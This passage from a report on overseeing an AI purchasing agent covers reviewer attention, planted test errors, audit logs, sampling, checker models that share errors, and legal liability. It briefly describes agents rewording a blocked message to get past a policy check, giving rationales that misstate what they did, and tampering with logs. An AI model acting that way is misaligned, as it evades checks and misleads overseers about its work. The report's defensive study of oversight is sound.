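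Medicine provides some evidence that such knowledge can fade. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers observed ordinary practice without randomly assigning doctors to use the AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

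None of this makes a good case for approving every step. A person who clicks through 115 prompts a day isn't really following the purchases, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend saving approvals for decisions that need human judgment and grouping related actions into one review. It is still disputed how well an inbox reviewer can judge a purchase after a year of seeing only questions and reports. The experiments here were too short to answer that, and the seven months of GitHub records don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

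### Asking for a prediction first

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. For an order to a new supplier, the inbox could show the original request and the three quotes, ask the reviewer to choose one, and only then reveal the agent's choice. If the two differ, the reviewer has to find out why. This prevents anchoring, in which people judge everything else in relation to the first answer they see.

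Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar techniques on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. The techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that lets its reviewers choose the inbox's design may lose the benefit.

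The method is also slow. If it adds three minutes to a six-minute review, the reviewer can decide fewer than seven items an hour instead of ten. Using it just for the 20 orders a month to new suppliers would add only an hour a month. It works best where the reviewer must weigh options, such as competing quotes. It won't reveal a fact that is missing from the item, such as a fourth quote that the agent failed to open.

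### Planting errors in the queue

A company can also insert faulty items deliberately and record how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The equipment buyer's inbox might contain an order whose delivery address differs from the request, or an invoice with one digit changed in the bank account number. The software must mark these items in a way the reviewer can't see and block any the reviewer approves, so that a test never becomes a real order or payment.

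Planting errors lets the company estimate its own detection rate, which it needs for the cost rule, but a useful estimate takes time. If the company plants ten errors in a month and the reviewer catches five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If it plants five a month for a year and the reviewer catches half of the 60, the range narrows to between 37% and 63%.

Planting ten errors among 240 real items would also raise the share of serious faults from under 1% to about 5%. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses once the targets became rare again. Feedback may have helped in the programming experiment as well. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice could account for some of this improvement.

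The effect may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, but it favours planting a few errors regularly over running an annual test.

Reviewers may resent being tested in secret. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to rate staff. A reviewer who expects to be punished for each miss has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which would raise the detection rate but also delay good purchases. The company should plant some unusual but correct items too, and count how many the reviewer rejects.

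### Limiting the number of items per person

There is no well-founded number of items after which a reviewer should stop. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people's accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71% in their first ten items to 61% by items 21 to 30. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people who judged whether writers had used AI showed no clear fatigue over a session. Neither task closely resembles purchasing, and the first result is exploratory. A company would do better to plant errors and check whether its own reviewers catch fewer of them late in the day.

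The queue formula gives a firmer reason for a limit. At 9.5 items an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time to a decision from two hours to about eight minutes. If the two reviewers spent ten minutes on each item instead of six, the average would be 27 minutes, and the detection rate would rise from 50% to 69% under the assumptions behind the earlier table. At $50 an hour, the second reviewer would cost about $5 per item.

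The choice of agent also affects how much work people have to review, and comparing agents only on accuracy can miss this difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 200 purchases, that would mean about 78 reviews with the first system and 59 with the second.

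### Keeping some purchases manual

Reviewers can keep their knowledge of purchasing by continuing to handle some purchases themselves. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

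If purchasing is similar, a reviewer will remember how to fill in an order long after losing the ability to spot a suspicious quote. The manual cases should therefore include comparing offers and dealing with suppliers, because typing orders into the system would only exercise the skill that lasts longer anyway. The company should pick the cases at random, because staff who choose their own may take the easy repeat orders. It should also share them among everyone who reviews the inbox, including the deputies who cover holidays.

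If the company kept ten of the 200 purchases manual and each took a clerk two hours, they would take 20 hours a month. That is a substantial amount of time to spend maintaining a skill, but only half of what approving all 2,400 steps would take.

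## Checking finished work afterwards

Reviewers see only the purchases that stop for review. If the agent mistakes a price per unit for a price per box, without doubting its reading or breaking a rule, the purchase finishes and is listed under "Completed". The company can then find the mistake only by opening the finished purchase. The inbox gives people little reason to do that, because a finished purchase can go unread for years without a complaint, whereas an unanswered question delays a colleague's equipment.

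Management targets can make this worse. Oliver Wyman's *How agentic AI can transform procurement* predicts that exceptions will become "the unit of management", with companies judging performance by how many arise, how long they stay open and whether they recur. An agent that bought the wrong machines without raising an exception would do well on all of these measures.

The silent failures in *When Errors Become Narratives* lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person found about 70% of them by reading the system's output as an ordinary user would and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. The system's owner then set aside half an hour a week to read this way and kept finding more than the automatic checks did. The study covers only failures that those checks had missed, so it can't show that people are better than software overall, but it does suggest that somebody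 should regularly read finished work that nothing has flagged.

### What another person needs to reconstruct a run

The checker, meaning whoever examines a finished purchase, wasn't there when it happened. The audit log therefore has to hold enough for a stranger to reconstruct the run. For the order to Marlow Laser, that would include:

| What the log holds | What the checker can find out |
|---|---|
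| The instruction, with any later answers | Whether the delegator asked for this machine |
| The permissions in force that day | Whether the agent could order $8,000 of equipment alone |
| The model version | Whether the fault began with a new version |
| The data the agent read | Which quote it saw, even if the supplier has since changed it |
| Every action, with its details, time and result | What the agent searched for, sent and received |
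| Approvals, and what the approver saw | Whether the screen showed the fact that mattered |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an auditor can conclude that the agent complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. If managers must approve orders above $10,000 and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can never decide whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. Such gaps seem to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

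The log also needs to include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contained only the final email, it would look as if nothing had been blocked, and the checker couldn't examine whether the agent had reworded the message to get around the policy.

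The log has to distinguish a check that found nothing from one that had no access to the data. During the 60-day failure, several diagnostic tools returned nothing because they lacked permission to look at the files concerned, and the system recorded that as normal. It could likewise log a sanctions search with an expired login as a search with no matches.

Even the recorded model version can be wrong. Hong notes that a configuration record shows which model the company requested, and that confirming which version the provider ran requires evidence from the call itself. For each call, the software should save the version the provider reports.

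### Recorded actions and stated reasons

An agent's log is better evidence of what it did than the explanation it writes. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can state in its rationale that it excluded trial accounts from a total when the database query that produced the total included them. A purchasing agent could similarly write that it had compared three warranties after opening only the price pages.

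Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. In their design, the software around the model writes each record as information moves, such as when a supplier's document enters the model's working memory or an order goes out.

Stated reasons still have some use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including the plans it rejected. If the agent noted that it dropped a supplier for slow delivery, the checker knows to open that supplier's quote and see whether the delivery was slow.

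The cause of a fault can be hard to find even with a complete log. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early automatic methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

### Who must be unable to change the log

The agent must not be able to alter the log. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. The delegator and the reviewer shouldn't be able to alter the log either, because they might want to hide a careless approval. The administrator who runs the agent might want to hide a bad configuration, so a different department, such as internal audit, should control the log.

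Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they protect their contents. The weakest is an ordinary database table, which anyone with access can edit unnoticed. Nobody can delete or reorder entries in an append-only log. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The strongest kind adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without trusting the company's system. If a hash-chained log has no signatures, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the codes after it. The company can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor, every evening.

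Checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests by Nian and colleagues.

Commercial products differ widely in how they keep records. Zapier warns users that deleting an agent also deletes its record of activity, so an employee could erase the history of a bad purchase by deleting the agent that made it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes unchangeable log files for eligible customers, with 99% of events appearing within 30 minutes. A company whose product deletes an agent's records along with the agent should copy them elsewhere as the agent works.

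A full log is a risk because it gathers prices, contracts and personal data in one place. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping coded identifiers in the main log and the full text in a separate store with restricted access.

### How many finished purchases to check

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's purchases are faulty. If exactly 1% were faulty, each randomly chosen purchase would be sound with probability 0.99, and *n* of them would all be sound with probability 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough checks to bring that probability down to 5%:

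0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

It must therefore check 299 purchases without finding a fault, but it makes only 200 a month. Auditors call this discovery sampling, which AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* recommends when faults are probably rare. Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* gives a shortcut called the Rule of Three, which is to divide 3 by the fault rate. Here that gives 300.

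This assumes that the checker notices every fault. If the checker notices a fraction *d* of faults, a purchase appears faulty with probability 0.01*d*, and the condition becomes (1 − 0.01*d*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The table uses detection rates from the range found in most experiments on human reviewers, and assumes that each check takes half an hour.

| Detection rate | Checks needed, with no fault found | Months of purchases | Hours of work |
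|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 75% | 398 | 2.0 | 199 |
| 50% | 598 | 3.0 | 299 |
| 40% | 748 | 3.7 | 374 |

An agent that meets the 1% target can easily fail this test. In the earlier example, 0.77% of the agent's purchases had a serious error, yet a perfect checker who examined 299 of them would find at least one such error about 90% of the time. A plan that tolerates one error needs 473 checks. When the true error rate is close to the target, telling them apart takes an impractical number of checks.

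The company can check fewer purchases if it only wants to know about those it has already made. If a checker that catches every fault examines 281 purchases chosen at random from a year's 2,400 and finds none faulty, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the year's purchases are faulty. This requires about 23 checks a month. However, the company gets the result only at the end of the year, and the result combines every version of the model that the agent used that year.

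### Checking the riskier purchases more often

A checker who picks purchases at random spends most of the time on ones that are probably fine. Suppose the company can check 40 purchases a month and, as before, the 20 orders to new suppliers each have a 5% chance of a serious error, while the other 180 each have a 0.3% chance. If the checker picks all 40 at random, they will review about 4 faulty purchases a year. If they check all 20 orders to new suppliers and a random 20 of the others, they will review about 13.

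Large sums and runs that took an unusual path deserve extra checks for the same reason. Unusual runs can show up in the audit log, for example when the agent tried again after a block, skipped a step it normally takes, or needed 40 actions for a purchase that usually takes 12.

Some checks must stay purely random, because the company chooses the risky categories from faults it already knows about. *When Errors Become Narratives* reviewed 15 incidents and found that in 12, the automatic audit had missed the failure because nobody had thought of checking that aspect of the system. A company that examined only new suppliers would miss a regular supplier that started quoting prices without tax. A dishonest supplier could also learn which orders escape inspection. Software should make the random choice after the run has finished, so that neither the agent nor the staff can predict it.

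The random checks are also needed to estimate the overall fault rate. Suppose the checker finds one fault among the 20 purchases from new suppliers and none among the 20 chosen at random. Each randomly chosen purchase represents nine, so the best estimate for the month is one fault in 200 purchases, or 0.5%, rather than the 2.5% found among the 40 checked.

### People, fixed rules and a second model

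Fixed rules take the least work to run, and software can apply them to all 200 purchases. The usual rule compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. It catches an overcharge or a missing machine, but it misses an order for the wrong machine if all three documents agree. In the $45,000 invoice example from *TRACE*, a rule that also checked the order's approval status and bid reference, which was empty, would have caught the problem.

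People can notice a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a laser cutter too wide for the workshop door. But they can check only a sample, and they may miss half of the faults in it.

A second model can check every finished purchase, including the warranty terms that a fixed rule can't interpret. In the system described in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a model criticised the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including an invented story and two bugs in its own program, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

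It makes sense to run the rules on every purchase, have the second model check those that pass, and have people examine a sample that includes purchases that passed both checks. The second model is less useful if it misses the same faults as the agent.

### Whether models share each other's errors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that they do, enough to make a panel of models much less informative than it looks.

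*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the test most like an audit. It used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including program code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56. Adding another session of that model raised the total to 64, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. Both models still missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

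Changing the model helped a good deal, but this may have been because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did about as well as the mixed pair, and a small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the original. The 85 also comes from one of the more favourable pairings. Across all pairings, mixed reviews found 45% to 57% of the errors, and same-model reviews found 30% to 43%.

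Models are especially likely to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. This is a good reason not to have the equipment buyer's own model check its purchases. Project Vend's supervising agent had the same weakness, since it ran on the same model as the agent it supervised.

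Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. No number of additional models with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

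A model checking finished work can be confident and wrong, and other models may make the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that only picks from fixed answers and states its confidence. On the errors Jev was most confident about, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

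Better models may make the overlap in errors worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In a long series of checks of the same kind, later checks also catch fewer and fewer errors, because the errors that get past the early checks are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this as a survivorship effect.

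Most of these studies used questions that people also disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different reading of the question. There is much less room for disagreement about whether an invoice matches an order, so the models' errors could overlap less in purchasing. Song's planted errors are closer to that case, and they still showed some overlap. On this evidence, one review by a strong model from another developer is worth having, but a panel of nine is mostly a waste of money. Purchases that either one clears should still be subject to random checks by people.

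### Finding a fault before it becomes expensive

How much harm a fault causes depends heavily on when somebody finds it. If the supplier's new bank details are false, a clerk who notices before the payment leaves loses only the time a phone call takes, but if nobody notices until a week later, the company may have lost $8,000.

Sampling alone finds faults slowly. Suppose the agent begins to misread one supplier's price list, which spoils ten purchases a month. If the company checks one purchase in five and notices half of the faults it checks, each spoiled purchase has a one-in-ten chance of discovery. On average, the company will discover the problem at the tenth spoiled purchase, after about a month. If each machine costs $1,200 to return, the ten returns will cost $12,000. If the company waited until the end of the quarter to check, 30 purchases could go wrong before anyone looked.

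A holding period allows time for checks. In one version, which Safin and Balta call "write staging", the agent writes a draft or pending record, and the authoritative record changes only when someone commits the draft. A bad draft can be discarded without affecting anything. Write staging needs a purchasing system that supports drafts, or a separate program that holds them.

The company should match each check to the time available. Checks by fixed rules and a second model take minutes, so they can run during the two hours that the purchasing system might hold an order. People need longer, but many suppliers allow 30 days for payment. If the company pays on the due date instead of at once, the clerk can examine finished purchases before the money leaves the company's account. The wrong machine will already be in the workshop by then, but the company can dispute the invoice before paying it.

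### Widening and withdrawing the agent's freedom

The results of these checks can also determine how much the agent may do alone. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes setting this separately for each skill. The agent would gain autonomy only after it has shown competence at that skill and a person has authorised the change, and would lose it automatically as soon as quality drops. Oliver Wyman advises companies to expand autonomy "lane by lane", starting with repeatable work.

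For the equipment buyer, regular and new suppliers would be separate lanes. While a person still approves every order, the company can build up a record with little extra work by checking those orders properly. With 180 orders a month to regular suppliers, it could collect 299 fault-free checks in about seven weeks. If the checker notices only half of the faults, it would need 598, which would take about 14 weeks. With 20 orders a month to new suppliers, even 299 would take 15 months, and the model will probably have changed by then. The company may therefore never have enough evidence to drop approval for new suppliers, and should plan to keep it.

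A few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent does no damage. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), agents repeated the same office tasks. On one change-request task, the agent passed the test in all 32 runs but did damage in four. An agent with that damage rate would get through eight runs without damage about a third of the time. Eight clean runs are compatible with a true damage rate of up to 37%.

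*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions, with automatic revocation, for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse. It is hard to tell when to revoke a permission. Suppose the company randomly checks 20 orders to regular suppliers a month, notices half of the faults in them, and revokes the agent's permission after a single serious one. At the normal fault rate of 0.3%, it would revoke the permission by mistake in about 3% of months. But if the fault rate jumped to 5%, the company would take about two months on average to notice.

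The company therefore needs faster triggers too, such as a rise in mismatched invoices or complaints from the loading bay. A new model version should be a trigger by itself. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, automatically demotes an agent when an error measure passes its limit, and gives a model upgrade as an example of a possible cause. The equipment buyer could return to full approval after each upgrade until the new version passes a test on old purchases.

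Only a few organisations have published what they did in practice. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first, an expert had to confirm each one. As accuracy improved, the body dropped that step and kept only a rule that sends low-confidence cases to an expert. The risk was acceptable because a department that receives the wrong document will usually notice. The same change would be riskier for purchase orders, because a supplier may welcome an unnecessary order and not question it.

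OpenAI has been more cautious with its own contracts. Its agent reads them overnight, marks unusual terms and cites its reasons, and finance experts still review the results (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI says that the review takes half as long as before, and that the finance team's workload grew from hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in under six months, with one new hire. Neither account gives error rates, so other companies can't tell how well the arrangements worked.

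*When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system whose owner used a program to compare the intended settings with the actual ones. After the program found no differences for a week, the owner let it correct future differences automatically. A bug then made it create the same duplicate entry three times. The owner restricted the program to reporting again and made it a standing rule that auditing software may observe but never change anything.

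## Who answers for the result

If every check fails and the agent orders an $8,000 laser cutter that nobody asked for, the supplier will still expect payment. The agent has no money and isn't a legal person who can owe any, so the claim goes to the company. An auditor or regulator would also start with the company and ask which employee was in charge. Safin and Balta warn that the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker grows longer and harder to see as agents act more independently. That rarely helps a company avoid a bill, but makes it much harder to say who inside the company should have prevented the mistake.

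### Contracts that nobody read

US law established decades ago, for much simpler software, that programs can form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that 49 states have adopted. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, it covers any "electronic agent", meaning a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts Legislature's version, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms.

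The federal E-SIGN Act, in force since October 2000, also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Attribution is usually easy to show for the equipment buyer, because the company set up the agent and gave it a purchasing account. It would be harder to show if a thief used the account or a prompt injection caused the order. A supplier who planted the injection could hardly enforce the contract, but an innocent supplier might be able to.

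An internal spending limit may not protect the company either. Suppose the agent may order up to $10,000 without approval but places an order for $12,000. A supplier that has received dozens of valid orders from the same account has good reason to think this one is valid too. The company can reduce the risk by stating in its terms that larger orders need a signed confirmation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests using the agent's software to show the other side how much authority the agent has.

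UETA gives some protection against mistakes, mainly to individuals. A person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. A company whose own agent misreads a quote has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. A small workshop's order for 100 laser cutters might meet that test, but an order for one machine with the wrong voltage probably would not.

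In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a currency exchange, led automated traders to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. Because the trading program always followed fixed rules, the court looked at what its programmer had known when writing it. Nobody writes a rule for each order that a language model places, so it is less clear whose knowledge would count. It might be the knowledge of the delegator who wrote the instruction.

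### What the agent tells other people

An agent can also make the company liable by giving someone false information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, concerned a man who booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that Air Canada did not allow this.

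Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, in effect treating the chatbot as responsible for itself. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it (Khan, 2024, *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*). It found that the airline owed customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the customer C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The website also had a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of the site against another.

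The case is famous but has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The chatbot also only gave information and bought nothing. Still, the tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page, and that reasoning extends easily to agents. If the equipment buyer wins a discount by promising a supplier ten orders a year, the company may have to answer for the promise.

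The software's vendor may be liable too. In a later US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge accepted that Workday might count as the employers' agent because they had handed part of their hiring to it. This was an early ruling and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Employers can still face a claim even if the vendor is also sued.

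The contract largely determines whether the company or its vendor pays for a loss. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to check how the contract divides the duties and to reconsider the project if the gaps leave them with more risk than they are willing to take. A company that accepts a vendor's standard terms without reading them may have to bear the whole loss.

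### Sanctions and liability without fault

Air Canada lost because it had not been careful enough, but under US sanctions law, care is not a complete defence. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies strict liability, which means it can fine a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a listed party. A company is therefore still liable if its AI agent cleared a listed supplier. Britain has had a similar rule for civil penalties since 2022.

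Apple paid about $467,000 in 2019 to settle a case that began with a failed name match. OFAC had listed a Slovenian software firm as "SIS d.o.o.", while Apple's records had it as "SIS DOO", and the screening tool did not connect the two. A language model would probably match the two names, but it can also skip the search and report that it found nothing, and OFAC could fine the company for that too.

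Care does affect the size of the fine. Under OFAC's guidelines, the fine for an $8,000 breach that isn't egregious starts at $10,000, or $4,000 if the company reports it voluntarily. OFAC then adjusts the amount for factors such as the quality of the company's compliance programme. The legal maximum for most sanctions programmes is $377,700 per violation in 2025. Saved search results from step 6 can therefore lower the fine, but they don't remove the liability.

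### Which processes need human oversight in the EU

The rules discussed so far determine who pays, but none requires a person to approve an order. The EU's AI Act does require human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. DLA Piper's list of areas where systems can be high-risk includes employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, but not purchasing. The classification depends on the use, so the same agent can be high-risk in the personnel department but not in purchasing.

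| What the agent does | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Buys equipment from other companies | Not high-risk |
| Checks a supplier's insurance certificate | Not high-risk |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Evaluates employees' performance | High-risk |
| Assesses a private individual's creditworthiness | High-risk |

The fourth row could apply to the inbox itself. If a company used an AI system to score its reviewers on how many planted errors they caught, that system could be high-risk even though the purchases were not.

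Some systems within the listed areas qualify for exceptions, for example some that only carry out a narrow procedural task. Systems that build profiles of individuals don't qualify, which excludes most agents that rank applicants. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on the classification.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override their decisions and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the company using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep the logs under its control for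 at least six months. The company must also tell workers before using the system on them.

Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. A hiring agent with an inbox could comply if its reviewers could actually notice and reverse bad decisions. The experiments on inattentive approval suggest that giving reviewers that ability is much harder than adding a button, and warning them about automation bias won't help much.

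The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

A high-risk system already in use before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a company that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 may be exempt at first. But agents change often, and a new underlying model could arguably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

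Companies that use purchasing agents also already have a duty under the Act to take measures that help staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Until July, the Act required them to ensure that understanding. A short course on how the equipment-buying agent fails would be a reasonable measure.

### Decisions about individual people

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the high-risk list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human review the case and contest the result.

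The right belongs to human beings, so a limited company that loses an order can't use it, but a self-employed repair technician whom the agent drops from the supplier list possibly could. Hiring is the clearer case, since a rejected applicant is always an individual and a job matters a great deal.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it less safe to rely on an employee's approval of each decision to keep it from being "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a low score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

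The judgment concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't directly settle cases where an agent recommends a decision and a colleague approves it. But the same reasoning could apply if the colleague nearly always agrees. European data protection authorities had already warned in 2018 that companies cannot avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

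Suppose a hiring agent ranks 300 applicants, and a recruiter spends ten minutes on the list before approving it. That is two seconds per person, and it would be hard to argue that the recruiter decided anything about most of them. Spending six minutes on each of 290 rejections would take 29 hours, which removes much of the reason for using the agent. The company could instead have the agent summarize each application and leave the ranking to the recruiter, although a slanted summary can still influence the result.

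The company also needs to be able to explain the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company should base that explanation on the log, not only on the agent's own account.

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. Its French counterpart, the CNIL, has also published a note on agents and data protection, according to Inside Global Tech.

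### Controls over the company's accounts

Even where the law doesn't require a person to approve a purchase, managers may have to show that the process is under control. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a company listed in the US must assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. The chief executive and the finance chief personally certify the company's reports, and can face criminal charges if they knowingly certify a false one.

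A separate rule requires listed companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific" authorisation. General authorisation lets managers approve a type of transaction in advance. A permission rule that allows orders up to $10,000 from regular suppliers could count as general authorisation, provided the company can show that the rule works. The equipment buyer spends $19.2 million a year, and in a small company an undetected error in that process could distort the accounts enough to mislead investors.

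Many US companies assess their controls with a framework from COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) treats the output of an AI system as a claim that someone has to validate. It also applies segregation of duties to the agent's settings, so whoever can change them should not also approve the agent's work. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* dates the guidance to 23 February 2026.

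A company "relies" on AI when management uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. At step 11, for example, the agent matches each invoice to the order and the delivery record. The company relies on the agent if a manager approves the payments after reading only the agent's results, but not if a clerk repeats the matching for all the invoices, or a sample of them, and documents the review.

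A company that relies on the agent needs stronger evidence. COSO asks for a record of the instructions, settings and model version, an explanation of how the company chose its samples, and proof that someone resolved the exceptions. It also wants companies to reassess the risks before a vendor's update affects their work, which could be difficult if the vendor updates the agent several times a year. COSO advises companies to consider whether simpler software would be more reliable, and an auditor can test a fixed rule more easily than a language model.

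In one case from COSO's guidance, an AI system estimated a company's unpaid expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the expense for the months in between. Staff found the gap when they compared the month's figures with what they had expected. The company then added an alert for changes in billing patterns and had a controller review the system's logic at each monthly close. COSO's guidance is not law, and its cases illustrate problems without measuring how often they occur.

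COSO also suggests that companies may come to judge an AI control by several tolerances, such as acceptable rates of error and data leakage, instead of pass or fail. This suits a system that is never perfectly consistent. But a 1% error rate matters more for payments than for the spelling of contact names, so a company would have to set each tolerance by the value of the errors as well as their number.

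FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms, gave more specific advice on AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that a decision with many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It asked firms to consider where a person should be involved, but did not tell them to have a person approve every step.

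### Dividing the responsibility

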